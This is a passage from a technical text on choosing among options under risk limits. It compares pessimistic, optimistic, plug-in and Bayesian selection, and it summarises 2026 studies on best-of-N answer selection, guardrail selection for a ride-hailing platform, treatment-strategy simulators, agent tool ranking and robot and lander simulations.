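| Optimistic | $\Delta_i+2\max_{j>i}w_j$ | plenty of data on every option worse than some good one |

An example with good and bad options shows the difference. Some of the options have a lot of data and the rest have almost none. If the well-tested options include a good one and no bad ones, choosing pessimistically yields a good option, while choosing optimistically yields a bad one with little data. If all the well-tested options are bad, choosing pessimistically yields one of them, while choosing optimistically yields a good option. For the reservoir operator, the better approach depends on whether the rules with long test records are the proven ones or the outdated ones.

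Pessimism has an advantage when there are many options. Suppose m of the K options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. Xiao and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that the regret bound for pessimism is then lower than the one for optimism with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(K-m)!}{K!}.$$

Optimism has the smaller regret bound in a fraction of cases equal to one divided by the number of ways to pick m options out of K. The pessimistic bound here equals the regret of the best well-tested option, and the optimistic bound equals the regret of the worst barely tested one. The optimistic bound is therefore smaller only if every well-tested option is worse than every barely tested one, which is true for just one of the possible picks. With two options, one of them well tested, the probability is 50%. With 20 options, 10 of them well tested, it is one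 in 184,756.

This comparison overstates the advantage of pessimism, because an optimist won't always choose the worst of the barely tested options. If only one of 20 options is well tested, the formula gives pessimism a 95% chance of the lower bound. But a pessimist then takes that option, which is a random pick from the list, and an optimist takes an almost random pick from the other 19, so their true regrets should be about equal. With ten well-tested options, the advantage is real, since the best of ten random options out of 20 is, on average, about the second best overall.

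Simulations that measure regret directly support this. Xiao and colleagues gave 100 observations to each option in a random half or quarter of the list. As the number of options grew, the share of problems in which pessimism had the lowest regret quickly approached one. With only two options, pessimism and optimism each had the lowest regret in half the problems.

They also simulated 100 options with means spaced 0.01 apart, running each rule 500 times. Pessimism had the lowest regret when 30% of the data came from either the best option or the tenth best and the rest was spread evenly. Optimism had the lowest regret when the best option, or the whole top ten, received a tiny share of the data.

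No rule is best for every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule there is a problem in which its regret is many times larger than that of another reasonable rule, and that this ratio has no upper limit as the data grow. They also show that pessimism has small regret whenever the data are good enough to estimate the best option's value accurately. Plug-in and optimistic selection don't have this property. These results assume that no more data will be collected. If more will be, optimism has the further advantage of directing tests to the options we know least about.

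### From means to tails

These theorems concern means. They cover failure rates, because a failure rate is the mean of a loss that is 0 or 1, but with margins as wide as Hoeffding's. They don't cover VaR or CVaR.

The main argument for pessimism does carry over, because it needs nothing except valid bounds. Suppose the upper bounds hold for all options at once. Let a be the option with the lowest bound and b the one that is truly safest. Then

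$$R_a\;\le\;U_a\;\le\;U_b\;=\;R_b+(U_b-R_b).$$

For any measure of tail risk, choosing by the bound limits the chosen option's extra risk to the gap between the safest option's true risk and its upper bound. Under plug-in selection, the limit also includes the margin of the chosen option, which may be the one with the least data. The guarantee from choosing by the bound is useful only if the safest option's bound is reasonably tight, which can take tens of thousands of runs for CVaR.

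Errors in estimating tail risk also have a different shape from those in Xiao and colleagues' simulations. The simulations used normally distributed noise, so a small sample was as likely to make an option look too good as too bad. When failures are rare, most small samples contain none, so a barely tested option usually looks perfect.

For example, suppose an established release rule has a true failure rate of 0.5% and has been run 2,000 times, while a new rule has been run 50 times. Plug-in selection picks the new rule if it has had no failures, and almost never otherwise. Choosing by the bound always picks the established rule, because even 50 runs without a failure give the new rule a bound of 5.8%.

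| New rule's true failure rate | Plug-in selection picks the new rule | Average extra risk, plug-in | Average extra risk, bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% of the time | 0.30 percentage points | 0 |
| 0.1% | 95% of the time | 0.02 percentage points | 0.40 percentage points |

Either method can be much worse than the other. The better method depends on how often new rules are riskier than the established one, and neither method takes that frequency into account.

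### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that the operator should take exactly this into account. Given the data D, the average regret of choosing option k is

$$E[R_k\mid D]-E[\min_j R_j\mid D].$$

The second term does not depend on the operator's choice, so the option with the lowest posterior mean risk has the lowest average regret. Since this holds for every possible data set, no other rule can have lower regret on average over the prior. In the doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) proves the equivalent result for rewards and concludes that, by this measure, choosing by the posterior mean should always be preferred to pessimism.

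In the example, suppose half of all new rules fail 1% of the time and half fail 0.1% of the time. After 50 runs without a failure, the new rule's posterior mean failure rate is 0.45%, below the established rule's 0.5%, so the new rule is the better choice. Plug-in selection happens to make the same choice. Its average extra risk is 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for choosing by the bound. But if more than about 56% of new rules fail 1% of the time, the posterior mean after 50 clean runs is above 0.5%, and a Bayesian would keep the established rule, as would someone choosing by the bound.

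Choosing by the posterior mean doesn't penalise uncertainty itself. A rule known to fail 1% of the time has the same posterior mean failure rate as a rule that is equally likely to fail 0% or 2% of the time, but the second would have a higher upper bound.

One reply is that the prior may be wrong, which is also the weak point of shrinkage, especially for tail risk. Aouali lists this as a limitation because the theory in the thesis assumes a correct prior, although the experiments showed some robustness to a wrong one.

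The other reply is that a guarantee and low average regret are different aims. Suppose the operator's risk limit is 0.8%. If the new rule truly fails 1% of the time, plug-in selection approves it in 61% of repetitions, and a Bayesian whose prior favours new rules does the same. A valid bound keeps the probability of approving such a rule at or below δ, whatever the share of risky rules. A regulator who doesn't share the operator's prior has good reason to ask for that guarantee, but an operator who trusts the prior and cares about the average result has little reason to accept a worse average in exchange for it.

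### What δ implies about costs

The Bayesian approach also gives a way to check whether a chosen δ is sensible. Suppose selecting an option brings a benefit B if it is safe and a harm H if it is unsafe, both compared with keeping the fallback. If the option is unsafe with probability p, selecting it is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,B\;\ge\;p\,H,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\;\le\;\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

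Accepting an option only when p is at most 5% makes sense if the harm is 19 times the benefit forgone by rejecting it. A threshold of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 9, and 1% to a ratio of 99. Someone who uses 5% by habit may find that their actual ratio is far from 19.

However, p is the probability that this option is unsafe given its data, while δ is the probability that a bound fails over repeated samples. The two can be close. For example, with a uniform prior on the failure rate and 299 runs without a failure, the probability that the rate is above 1% is 4.9%, and the exact 95% upper bound is about 1%. But a uniform prior implies that options fail half the time on average, which is far too pessimistic for most purposes. With a more favourable prior, p is smaller, and accepting options only when the bound passes implies that the harm is more than 19 times the benefit.

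The probability p can also be much higher than δ. In the earlier example of an agency that tests 1,000 candidates, 45 of the 78 it approved were unsafe even though δ was 5%. For such an agency, p after an approval is 58%, so using an approved candidate is worthwhile only if the harm is less than about three quarters of the benefit.

With 20 options, the union correction tests each at 0.25%, which on the same reading corresponds to a harm of 399 times the benefit. Lengthening the list therefore raises this ratio even when the actual harms and benefits stay the same. This is consistent with limiting the probability of any false certification, but it is hard to justify if the aim is to weigh harms and benefits for the option finally used.

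### Pessimism in best-of-N selection

Two studies from 2026 compare cautious selection with selection by the estimate. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, study best-of-N sampling, as Schweisthal and colleagues do, but their options are the N answers to a single prompt, and their estimates are a reward model's scores for those answers.

Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and the penalty is the network's prediction error on a new answer. A large error suggests an unusual answer, whose score is less reliable. The penalty differs between answers, so it can change their ranking.

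They tested the method with one small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and N up to 512. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard covers a range of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
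| Reward score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward score with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalised score also beat the best result of plain best-of-N at any N (79.3%), so the penalty did more than undo the damage from a large N.

This is less clearly a success for confidence bounds. On the other two datasets, the best method was to ignore the reward score and pick the most typical answer, so using the score made the results worse. The penalty is also only a prediction error, with no stated probability of covering the true value, and the outcome measured is average accuracy rather than tail risk.

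Yu and colleagues reached 81.0% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 with a penalty based on the reward model's features, but no more than 74.9% with one based on a random network's features, whatever weighting they tried. A cautious rule helps only if its margins are large for the options whose estimates are wrong.

### Guardrail selection under interference

In the preprint *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, Kim, Byun and Jang (2026) study a choice with both a utility and a limit. A ride-hailing platform offers drivers incentives in some zones of a city, which draws drivers there from neighbouring zones. Each option is a set of zones to receive incentives, and its utility is the gain in total trips. The platform must not reduce trips in 46 underserved zones by more than a fixed tolerance. This limit applies to the average loss in a vulnerable group, not to tail risk.

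Kim and colleagues built a simulator from 3.1 million trips in New York City and invented the treatment effects, so they know which options are truly safe. In each repetition, they used half of the experimental data to generate 8 to 16 options and the other half to evaluate them. Few experimental rounds match the exact pattern of incentives that an option would create, so the estimates rely on similar patterns and may be biased. The simultaneous bounds in their method, ESGUARD, therefore allow for both this bias and sampling error. ESGUARD selects the option with the highest estimated gain among those that pass, or changes nothing if none pass.

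The table shows 4,800 repetitions with six months of data, in a scenario where only the underserved zones lose trips. Gains are in trips per half-hour slot, and abstaining counts as a gain of zero.

| Rule | Unsafe selections | Abstentions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate within the tolerance | 755 of 4,722 | 1.6% | 307 |
| Bound for sampling error only | 26 of 3,697 | 23.0% | 214 |
| ESGUARD | 2 of 3,571 | 25.6% | 176 |

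ESGUARD nearly eliminates unsafe selections but gives up 43% of the gain. On these figures, it is better than choosing by the estimate if the harm from an unsafe selection is equivalent to losing more than about 840 trips per slot, or 2.7 times the average gain from choosing by the estimate. Most of the protection comes from the allowance for sampling error. Adding the allowance for bias reduces the gain by another 39 trips per slot and prevents 24 more unsafe selections in 4,800 repetitions, which is worthwhile only if the harm from each one is equivalent to losing at least about 7,800 trips.

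Caution is worth much more when the most useful options are also the most dangerous, which was not the case in a second scenario, where all zones could lose trips to their neighbours. Unsafe options there tended to have low total gains, so ranking by gain already avoided most of them. Choosing by the estimate led to only 25 unsafe selections in 4,800 repetitions, and ESGUARD led to none. The harm from an unsafe selection would have to be about 29 times the average gain to justify ESGUARD's lower gain.

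Whether the bound beats the estimate also depends on how many of the options are unsafe. In the main comparison, 34% were unsafe, but only 1% to 2% were when Kim and colleagues generated the options with a more flexible model. Choosing by the estimate then picked an unsafe option in at most 2.1% of selections in the scenario where only underserved zones lose trips. ESGUARD made no unsafe selections, almost never abstained, and kept 95% of the gain from choosing by the estimate.

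Lowering the limit on the estimates did not work as a substitute for a bound. Kim and colleagues divided the tolerance by various factors, but applied the resulting limit to the same estimates that had generated the options. About half of the selections were unsafe, however strict the limit. Under the equal-margin result, a stricter limit can replace a bound, but only if the margin covers the errors in the estimates.

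ESGUARD abstained less often when it had more data. With one month of data, it abstained in 76% of repetitions in the scenario where only underserved zones lose trips. The table gives the later figures.

| Data | Abstentions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 51.4% | 87 |
| Six months | 25.6% | 176 |
| One year | 11.9% | 225 |
| Two years | 4.0% | 259 |

More data don't help if the model behind the bound is wrong. ESGUARD assumes that a zone is affected only by its own incentive and by the share of its immediate neighbours that receive one. When the simulated effects instead followed the flow of trips between distant zones, 56% of its selections were unsafe. Under some other violations of the assumption, unsafe selections became more frequent as data accumulated, because the bounds narrowed around biased estimates.

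### Sampling error inside the CVaR

In all the comparisons so far, the risk is the true risk of the option chosen from the sample. In the preprint *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) instead calculate the CVaR over the sample and the future outcome together. Suppose a retailer sets the stock of thousands of products, each from its own sales history. If the retailer pools the losses from all the products and averages the worst 5%, some of those worst losses will come from unusual demand and others from unusual samples that led to poor choices.

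Besbes and Rieger split the regret of a selection rule into two parts:

- **Post-sample regret** is the average difference between the chosen option's CVaR and the lowest possible CVaR.
- **The sample-risk premium** is the amount by which the CVaR of the pooled losses exceeds the average CVaR of the chosen options.

The premium is always zero for mean losses, because averaging within samples and then across them gives the overall average. CVaR doesn't have this property, which is another reason to be careful when applying results about means to tails.

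The premium can be positive even when every choice is optimal. In Besbes and Rieger's example, the tail fraction is one half. Option 0 always loses 1. Option 1 loses nothing with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. Both have a CVaR of 1, so either choice is optimal. Suppose the decision maker looks at one past outcome and picks option 0 if option 1 would have lost 2 then, and option 1 otherwise. The pooled losses are 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half consists of all the 2s and 1s and a few of the 0s, and its average is 1.25, compared with 1 for always using either option.

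This premium arises because different samples lead to different choices, which have different loss distributions. It compares only true risks, so it is distinct from the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option's estimate is too optimistic.

When the decision is a quantity, such as how much to order, and the loss distribution is smooth near its VaR, large samples give approximately

$$\text{regret}\;\propto\;\text{bias}^2+(1+\kappa)\times\text{variance},$$

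where bias and variance describe how the chosen quantity differs from the best one across samples. For a squared loss and a tail fraction of 5%, κ is about 0.6 when outcomes follow one gamma distribution, 8.8 for an exponential distribution and 428 for a very skewed lognormal one. These are limits, and real samples may be far from them. In a simulation with a truncated version of the lognormal distribution and 1,600 observations, the premium was 14 times the post-sample regret, while the limit was 418. Even so, the premium made up about 74% to 97% of regret in all the paper's numerical examples, which used the ordinary method of minimising the sample's CVaR.

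Besbes and Rieger's result favours any rule that makes nearly the same choice from one sample to the next, even if the choice is slightly biased, though they don't test selection by upper bounds. Choosing the lowest bound is often this consistent when one good option has much more data than the others. A hard limit may make the choice vary, if a useful option passes in some samples and the decision maker uses the fallback in the rest. This variation matters to the retailer because the pooled losses are the retailer's actual losses. The reservoir operator has one sample and one dam, so once the sample is collected, only the true risk of the chosen rule matters.

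## How conservative selection ends with an option of little use

Cautious selection can lose utility for two reasons, and more data removes only one of them. Suppose the most useful release rule has a utility of 0.90 but exceeds a 1% risk limit. The best rule within the limit has a utility of 0.80 and a true failure rate of 0.5%. The fallback, keeping the reservoir nearly empty, has a utility of 0.30.

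The operator loses 0.10 because of the limit, however many runs there are. The rest of the loss depends on whether the 0.80 rule passes its test. With 20 rules and 2,000 runs per rule, it passes 33% of the time. If no other useful rule has a realistic chance of passing, the operator loses another 0.33 on average. With 8,000 runs per rule, the 0.80 rule passes about 99% of the time, and this additional loss falls below 0.01.

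In general,

$$u_{\text{free}}-u_{\text{chosen}}=\underbrace{(u_{\text{free}}-u_{\text{limit}})}_{\text{price of the limit}}+\underbrace{(u_{\text{limit}}-u_{\text{chosen}})}_{\text{price of uncertainty}},$$

where $u_{\text{free}}$ is the best utility without a limit and $u_{\text{limit}}$ is the best utility among options that truly satisfy it. Regret, as defined at the start, is only the second term. An operator whose procedure keeps choosing the nearly empty reservoir needs to know which price is responsible, because more testing can't lower the first.

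### Both prices in a treatment simulator

The preprint *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) compares a limit on the mean loss with a limit on its tail. In the main experiment, the options are 21 strategies for treating simulated sepsis patients, ranging from no treatment to an average of about 34 treatments per patient. Utility is the share of patients who survive, which ranges from 10% to 96% across the strategies. The loss is the number of treatments a patient receives, which should stay within a budget.

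The point-estimate rule picks the strategy with the highest estimated survival among those whose estimated mean cost is within the budget. The tail rule considers only strategies whose cost exceeds the budget for at most 20% of patients. Both rules use a model that Kim and Jang fitted to the recorded histories (trajectories) of simulated patients. The results are averages over seven budgets, with regret in percentage points of survival.

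| Trajectories | Point-estimate rule: overruns | Regret | Tail rule: overruns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.6% | 4.85 | 0% | 16.37 |
| 5,000 | 2.9% | 2.89 | 0% | 15.36 |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0.72 | 0% | 15.65 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0.57 | 0% | 16.33 |

The point-estimate rule improves as trajectories are added because the records cover more of the combinations of state and treatment that the strategies produce. With 1,000 trajectories, 26.5% of the simulated test patients passed through a combination that the records didn't contain. With 5,000, this fell to 7.7%.

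The tail rule's regret hardly changes, because most of it comes from the rule's stricter limit. Kim and Jang count an overrun when the chosen strategy's true mean cost exceeds the budget, and they measure regret against the best strategy whose true mean cost is within it. Both measures use the point-estimate rule's limit. The tail rule rarely breaks this looser limit, but it had a large regret of 14.3 points even when Kim and Jang gave it the exact survival rates and cost distributions.

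The stricter limit keeps more patients within the budget, a benefit that these measures leave out. At a budget of 12 treatments, the point-estimate rule's choice exceeded the budget for 42.7% of patients, compared with 12.6% for the tail rule's choice. If the budget is a lifetime dose limit for each patient, the point-estimate rule is unsuitable even when its choice never exceeds the budget on average.

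How much survival the limit costs depends on the share of patients that the decision maker allows over the budget. At the same budget of 12, the best strategy by mean cost has a survival rate of 79.9%. Subtracting the reported regrets gives the survival rates under the tail rule:

| Patients allowed over the budget | Survival under the chosen strategy |
|---|---|
| 2% | 33.5% |
| 5% | 37.9% |
| 10% | 43.5% |
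| 20% | 53.3% |
| 30% | 63.0% |
| 40% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 77.4% |

A 2% or 5% tolerance sounds reasonable for a safety rule, but here it more than halves the survival rate.

The tail rule compares the share of simulated costs above the budget with the tolerance, without a confidence bound, so it is plug-in selection applied to a tail risk. Kim and Jang do derive a bound from the DKW inequality. With 21 strategies and 200 simulated costs for each, its margin is 13 percentage points at 95% confidence. A decision maker who wanted to guarantee a risk of at most 20% would then have to set the tolerance at 7%. The exact binomial bound would allow a tolerance of 12%, or about 17% with 2,000 costs per strategy.

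Interpolating in the table roughly estimates how much survival is lost to uncertainty. At a budget of 12, the loss is about 13 points with the DKW slack, 8 with the exact bound, and 2 or 3 with the exact bound and ten times as many cost samples. This is in addition to the 27 points lost to the 20% limit itself. Extra cost samples are easy to generate in a simulator, but in a trial each one comes from a person. Kim and Jang also use data from a real trial of app notifications with 349 participants and 17 options, where the slack is 10 points.

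### Errors that more data don't remove

More data reduces the loss from uncertainty only if the model can fit the true costs. Kim and Jang also simulated tumour treatment, where they estimated costs with a ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. It overestimated the cost of treatment by about 9%, whether they had 1,000 trajectories or 100,000. The tail rule's regret stayed at about 14 points, compared with an average of about 6 when it used exact costs. A decision maker who saw only the regret could easily mistake this lasting loss for the loss caused by the limit itself.

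The same kind of model failed in the opposite direction in a third environment, which combines real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes. The ridge regression underestimated costs by only 5.3% on average, but its errors for individual strategies ranged from −28% to +79%. The tail rule then recommended a strategy with a mean cost over the budget 11.7% to 15.0% of the time. Its choices exceeded the budget for about 32% of patients, compared with a tolerance of 20%. The point-estimate rule, by contrast, went over the budget in 93% to 97% of its recommendations.

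A tail limit gave some protection here because it left room for error, but it can't replace an accurate cost estimate for each option. Kim and Jang's theoretical ceiling of 33% happened to hold, although the errors were too large for the theorem to guarantee it.

### Options at the limit

If an option's true risk is exactly at the limit, a valid 95% upper confidence bound rules it out at least 95% of the time, even with a correct model and however large the sample.

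An option slightly inside the limit passes with enough runs. If the limit is 1% and the true failure rate is 0.9%, an option tested alone passes 9% of the time with 2,000 runs and 95% of the time with 100,000. But for any number of runs, an option close enough to the limit will usually not pass.

Kim and Jang cite a general version of this problem from Liyang Sun's *Empirical welfare maximization with constraints* (2026). In Sun's setting, a government decides who is eligible for a programme and must keep the expected cost within a budget, but it has to estimate both the cost and the welfare gain from data. Sun shows that no statistical rule can be both efficient and feasible for every possible population. Where the budget binds exactly, the welfare loss doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

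Two possible populations illustrate the reason. In the first, the best programme costs exactly the budget. In the second, it costs slightly more, by too little for the sample to detect. A feasible rule has to reject the programme in the second population nearly every time, because accepting it would exceed the budget. Since the data look almost the same in both, the rule also rejects the programme in the first, where it is affordable. More data let the government detect smaller overruns, but some will always be too small to detect.

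Caution isn't always wasteful, because the loss still vanishes for any population in which the best affordable programme costs clearly less than the budget. Kim and Jang avoid the problem in their guarantee by comparing the chosen option with the best one that meets a stricter tolerance. With a 13-point slack, they would compare a choice made at 20% with the best option at 7%, which gives up a lot of survival in the sepsis example.

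### Margins that only inactive options can pass

If the risk limit is below the upper confidence bound for an option with no failures in testing, no tested option can pass. The operator is left with an option known to be safe without the test, such as keeping the reservoir empty. If the limit is only a little above that bound, options can pass, but mostly those that do very little.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 0.5% and there are 20 rules with 2,000 runs each. After the union correction, a rule passes only if it fails at most once. A rule that fails 0.25% of the time, half the limit, has a 4% chance of passing. A rule that nearly always keeps the reservoir empty, and fails in one run out of 5,000, has a 94% chance. The first rule may earn three times as much from power, but the method compares utility only among rules that pass.

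An operator can tell that the conservative bounds are the cause when the approved options all have perfect or nearly perfect records. Changing the utilities of the other options does not change the choice. If the limit itself excludes the useful options, their estimated risks are above the limit, and more runs confirm this.

### Uneven testing rewards what was already in use

Logs of past decisions contain many examples of what the old system preferred and few of anything else, so a cautious selector tends to repeat the old choices.

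Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, shows how much utility conservative selection can lose. The options are software tools that an AI agent in a simulated company may use to read documents, close support tickets or apply customer discounts. Completing a task adds 1 to utility. Costs are subtracted, as are 2 points for an unsafe outcome, such as closing a ticket without current approval. Doing nothing scores zero. The logged decisions came from a policy that usually took the cheapest available tool and otherwise picked at random.

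Li estimated the value of each tool with a doubly robust method, in which a model predicts the reward and logged outcomes correct the model's errors. Outcomes get more weight when they come from tools that the old policy rarely chose. The ordinary selector takes the tool with the highest score. The conservative selector requires at least five logged uses of the tool in the same kind of situation, subtracts a penalty where the decision trees in its model disagree, and does nothing if the remaining score is too low.

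| Setting | Ordinary selector's utility | Conservative selector's utility | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate observations, 6,000 logged decisions | 0.585 | 0.526 | 10% |
| Noisy observations | 0.503 | 0.336 | 33% |
| Noisy, little random choice in the log | 0.475 | 0.252 | 47% |
| Noisy, 600 logged decisions | 0.421 | 0.121 | 71% |

The requirement of five uses explains much of this. Li defined a situation by eight features, including the type of task, the number of records and the state of the service, so even 6,000 decisions left many combinations of situation and tool with too few examples. In those cases, the selector rejected useful tools for lack of data.

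The conservative selector lost utility without improving safety. In the noisy setting, it acted on 43% of tasks, down from 74%, yet unsafe outcomes went from 0.81% of all tasks to 0.88%. That small difference could be chance, but as a share of the tasks on which the selector acted, unsafe outcomes rose from about 1.1% to 2.0%. The main danger was out-of-date information about approvals, and the trees could all make the same prediction from the same wrong information. The penalty therefore applied to a kind of uncertainty that was largely unrelated to the unsafe outcomes.

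Always using the tool that checks approvals before acting was a much simpler form of caution and worked better, with a utility of 0.456 and no unsafe outcomes. Li calls the conservative selector a heuristic and says that tree disagreement is not a calibrated confidence bound, so the experiment doesn't count against valid bounds. It does show that reducing activity is different from reducing risk.

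### Useful options often have more variable losses

An option that responds to circumstances tends to have more variable costs than one that ignores them. An example that Kim and Jang use to prove a mathematical point about tails also illustrates this problem. At each of two stages, one strategy treats only the patients who have a certain condition, which is half of them. The other flips a coin for each patient at each stage to decide whether to treat. Both use one treatment per patient on average.

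With a budget of one treatment per patient, the strategy that treats patients with the condition exceeds the budget for half of all patients, and the strategy that flips a coin exceeds it for a quarter. Over ten stages with a budget of nine, the shares are one half and one in 1,024. A limit on the tail therefore favours the coin flip. If the condition is what makes treatment worthwhile, the limit rejects the strategy that treats the right people.

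That loss results from the limit itself. More variable losses can also increase how much is given up because of uncertainty, since a bound that uses the observed spread is wider for them. With 100 runs, the usual 95% upper bound on a mean is 0.16 above the sample mean if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.82 above it if the standard deviation is 5. The two effects look similar because in both cases the rejected options have average losses close to those of the chosen one, but a larger spread.

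A third rule in Kim and Jang's study penalises spread permanently. They call it the upper-bound rule, and it accepts a strategy if

$$\text{estimated mean cost}+\kappa\times\text{standard deviation of the cost}\;\le\;\text{budget}.$$

The standard deviation measures how much the cost differs between patients, and it doesn't shrink as the analyst collects data, so this rule doesn't use a confidence bound on either the mean or tail risk. If costs have a standard deviation of 6 treatments and κ is 0.5, the rule adds 3 treatments to the mean whether the analyst has data on 100 patients or a million. A 95% upper bound on the mean would add about 1 treatment with 100 patients and 0.01 with a million. The rule's poor survival in the sepsis simulator, with an average regret of 19.9 points, therefore isn't evidence of how well selection by upper confidence bounds works.

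### Caution added several times over

A cautious decision maker can have a sensible reason for tightening each of the tail fraction, δ, the correction for many options and the risk limit, but the combined effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose the operator wants a severe-flood probability of at most 2%. If the loss is 1 in a severe flood and 0 otherwise, this is the same as limiting CVaR to 0.4 at a tail fraction of 5%. Each row of the table adds one precaution to those above it. The last column is for a rule with a true flood probability of 0.5%, a quarter of the operator's original limit.

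| Precaution | Floods allowed in 2,000 runs | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within the limit | 40 | over 99.9% |
| 95% exact bound | 29 | over 99.9% |
| Correction for 20 rules | 23 | over 99.9% |
| δ cut from 5% to 1% | 20 | 99.8% |
| Tail fraction cut from 5% to 2.5% | 6 | 13% |
| CVaR limit cut from 0.4 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.05% |

The statistical precautions (the bound, the correction and δ) halve the number of floods allowed, but this rule still passes nearly every time. The last two changes, which halve the tail fraction and the limit, exclude it. They permanently lower the acceptable flood probability from 2% to 0.5%, whereas the effect of the statistical precautions fades as runs accumulate.

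Changing the risk measure but keeping the same percentage has a similar effect. Kim and Jang tested a CVaR rule that requires the average of the worst 20% of costs to be within the budget. This is much stricter than letting 20% of costs exceed the budget. If costs were normally distributed, the CVaR rule would allow only about 8% of them to exceed it.

The table shows, for both rules, the true probability of exceeding the budget divided by the tolerated probability of 20%. The fourth environment is aircraft engine maintenance, where the budget is measured in crew-hours.

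| Environment | Tail rule | CVaR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Tumour | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Intensive care | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Engine maintenance | 0.30 | 0.06 |

A decision maker who tolerates 20% therefore gets between 1% and 3% with the CVaR rule. At a tolerance of 10%, the ratios are even lower, between 0.02 and 0.16. The tail rule also leaves some of the tolerance unused, partly because the next more useful option may be well over the limit.

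These ratios are averages. The average for each budget was within the tolerance, but the tail rule's individual choices exceeded it in up to 47.9% of cases because the rule has no margin for sampling error. These choices exceeded the ceiling that includes the DKW slack in at most 0.4% of cases.

Most of the difference between the rules comes from how strict they are, and little of it from which feature of the tail they measure. When Kim and Jang compared the rules at settings that gave the same true probability of exceeding the budget, utilities under the CVaR and upper-bound rules were on average within 0.8 percentage points of the tail rule's in the sepsis, tumour and intensive-care environments. In engine maintenance the gaps were 4.9 and 5.3 points, but these came from a single budget, which only two options met on average and at which choosing the worse one lowered utility by 56 points.

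The regret from a limit can differ greatly between similar budgets. With 15% random error added to the estimates, the tail rule's regret was 56.3 points at a budget of 3 crew-hours and 0.6 points at 4 crew-hours.

### Allowing for uncertainty without a worst case

A selection method can account for uncertainty without favoring the best-documented option. In the preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose how to train a simulated robot from limited data. The options are 25 or 30 ways of weighting speed against effort in the robot's reward. Plug-in selection estimates the robot's mass, friction and damping from recorded movements and tests every option in one simulator with those values. The ensemble method resamples the records, builds 12 slightly different simulators and picks the option with the best average score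 across them.

For small errors in a single parameter λ, the average score of an option is approximately

$$J(\hat\lambda)+\tfrac12\,J''(\hat\lambda)\,s^2,$$

where $J$ is the option's score as a function of the parameter, $\hat\lambda$ is the estimate and $s^2$ is its variance. The second term lowers the score of an option that loses more from an error in one direction than it gains from an equal error in the other. An option isn't penalised merely because its score is uncertain. The adjustment also disappears as the estimate becomes precise, so it adds nothing to the price of the limit.

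The table shows success scores on the true robot for two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, averaged over 300 repetitions. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Robot | Recorded episodes | Plug-in | Ensemble | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 0.933 | 0.956* | 0.991 |
| Hopper | 80 | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.991 |
| Hopper | 320 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 0.585 | 0.594 | 0.689 |
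| Walker2d | 80 | 0.594 | 0.616* | 0.689 |
| Walker2d | 320 | 0.590 | 0.610* | 0.689 |

The ensemble did better in all six combinations, by 0.005 to 0.023, but the gain was significant in only three. For Hopper, the gain was largest with the least data, as expected. For Walker2d, it was largest with more data, and plug-in selection hardly improved with 16 times as many episodes, so something other than sampling error probably limited the choice. In some cases, the bad outcomes improved more than the average. For example, with 20 episodes on Hopper, the 10th percentile of the score rose from 0.764 to 0.930.

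This method shows that an allowance for uncertainty that takes little compute can raise utility instead of lowering it. But the method averages over simulators and gives no guarantee for the chosen option, so it doesn't replace an upper bound where a risk limit applies.

The preprint *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information* (Patel, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to choose the strength of a penalty in advance. A simulated spacecraft has to pick a landing site while rocks and slopes become visible only near the ground. One rule scores each site by its estimated quality minus a multiple of σ, which represents the detail not yet visible. The multiple comes from the CVaR of a normal distribution and grows as the tail fraction shrinks.

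Patel and colleagues found that the tail fraction with the best results in the worst 1% of landings depended on how late the detail appeared. A fraction that was nearly the best when the detail appeared earlier was not when the detail appeared later. For their main results, they used a tail fraction of 80% for a planner that heads straight for its target and 25% for one that also explores. These correspond to penalties of 0.35σ and 1.27σ, compared with 2.06σ for a conventional 5%. Choosing by estimated quality alone did well on average but worse in the lower tail.

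The tail fraction here is a tuning setting, not a measure of which landings the designers care about. σ is an assumed measure of missing detail, with no confidence level. Across nine combinations of timing and amount of hidden detail, four different rules each had the best risk-averse score at least once.

Uneven testing also occurs in this study, where some sites have a low σ only because the spacecraft's sensor happened to cover them early. Patel and colleagues therefore tried basing the strength of caution on the largest σ among all reachable sites. They write that this consistently beat using each site's own σ, but using each site's own σ came out best in three of the nine combinations they compared.

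## Optimistic selection under a safety limit while data are still coming in

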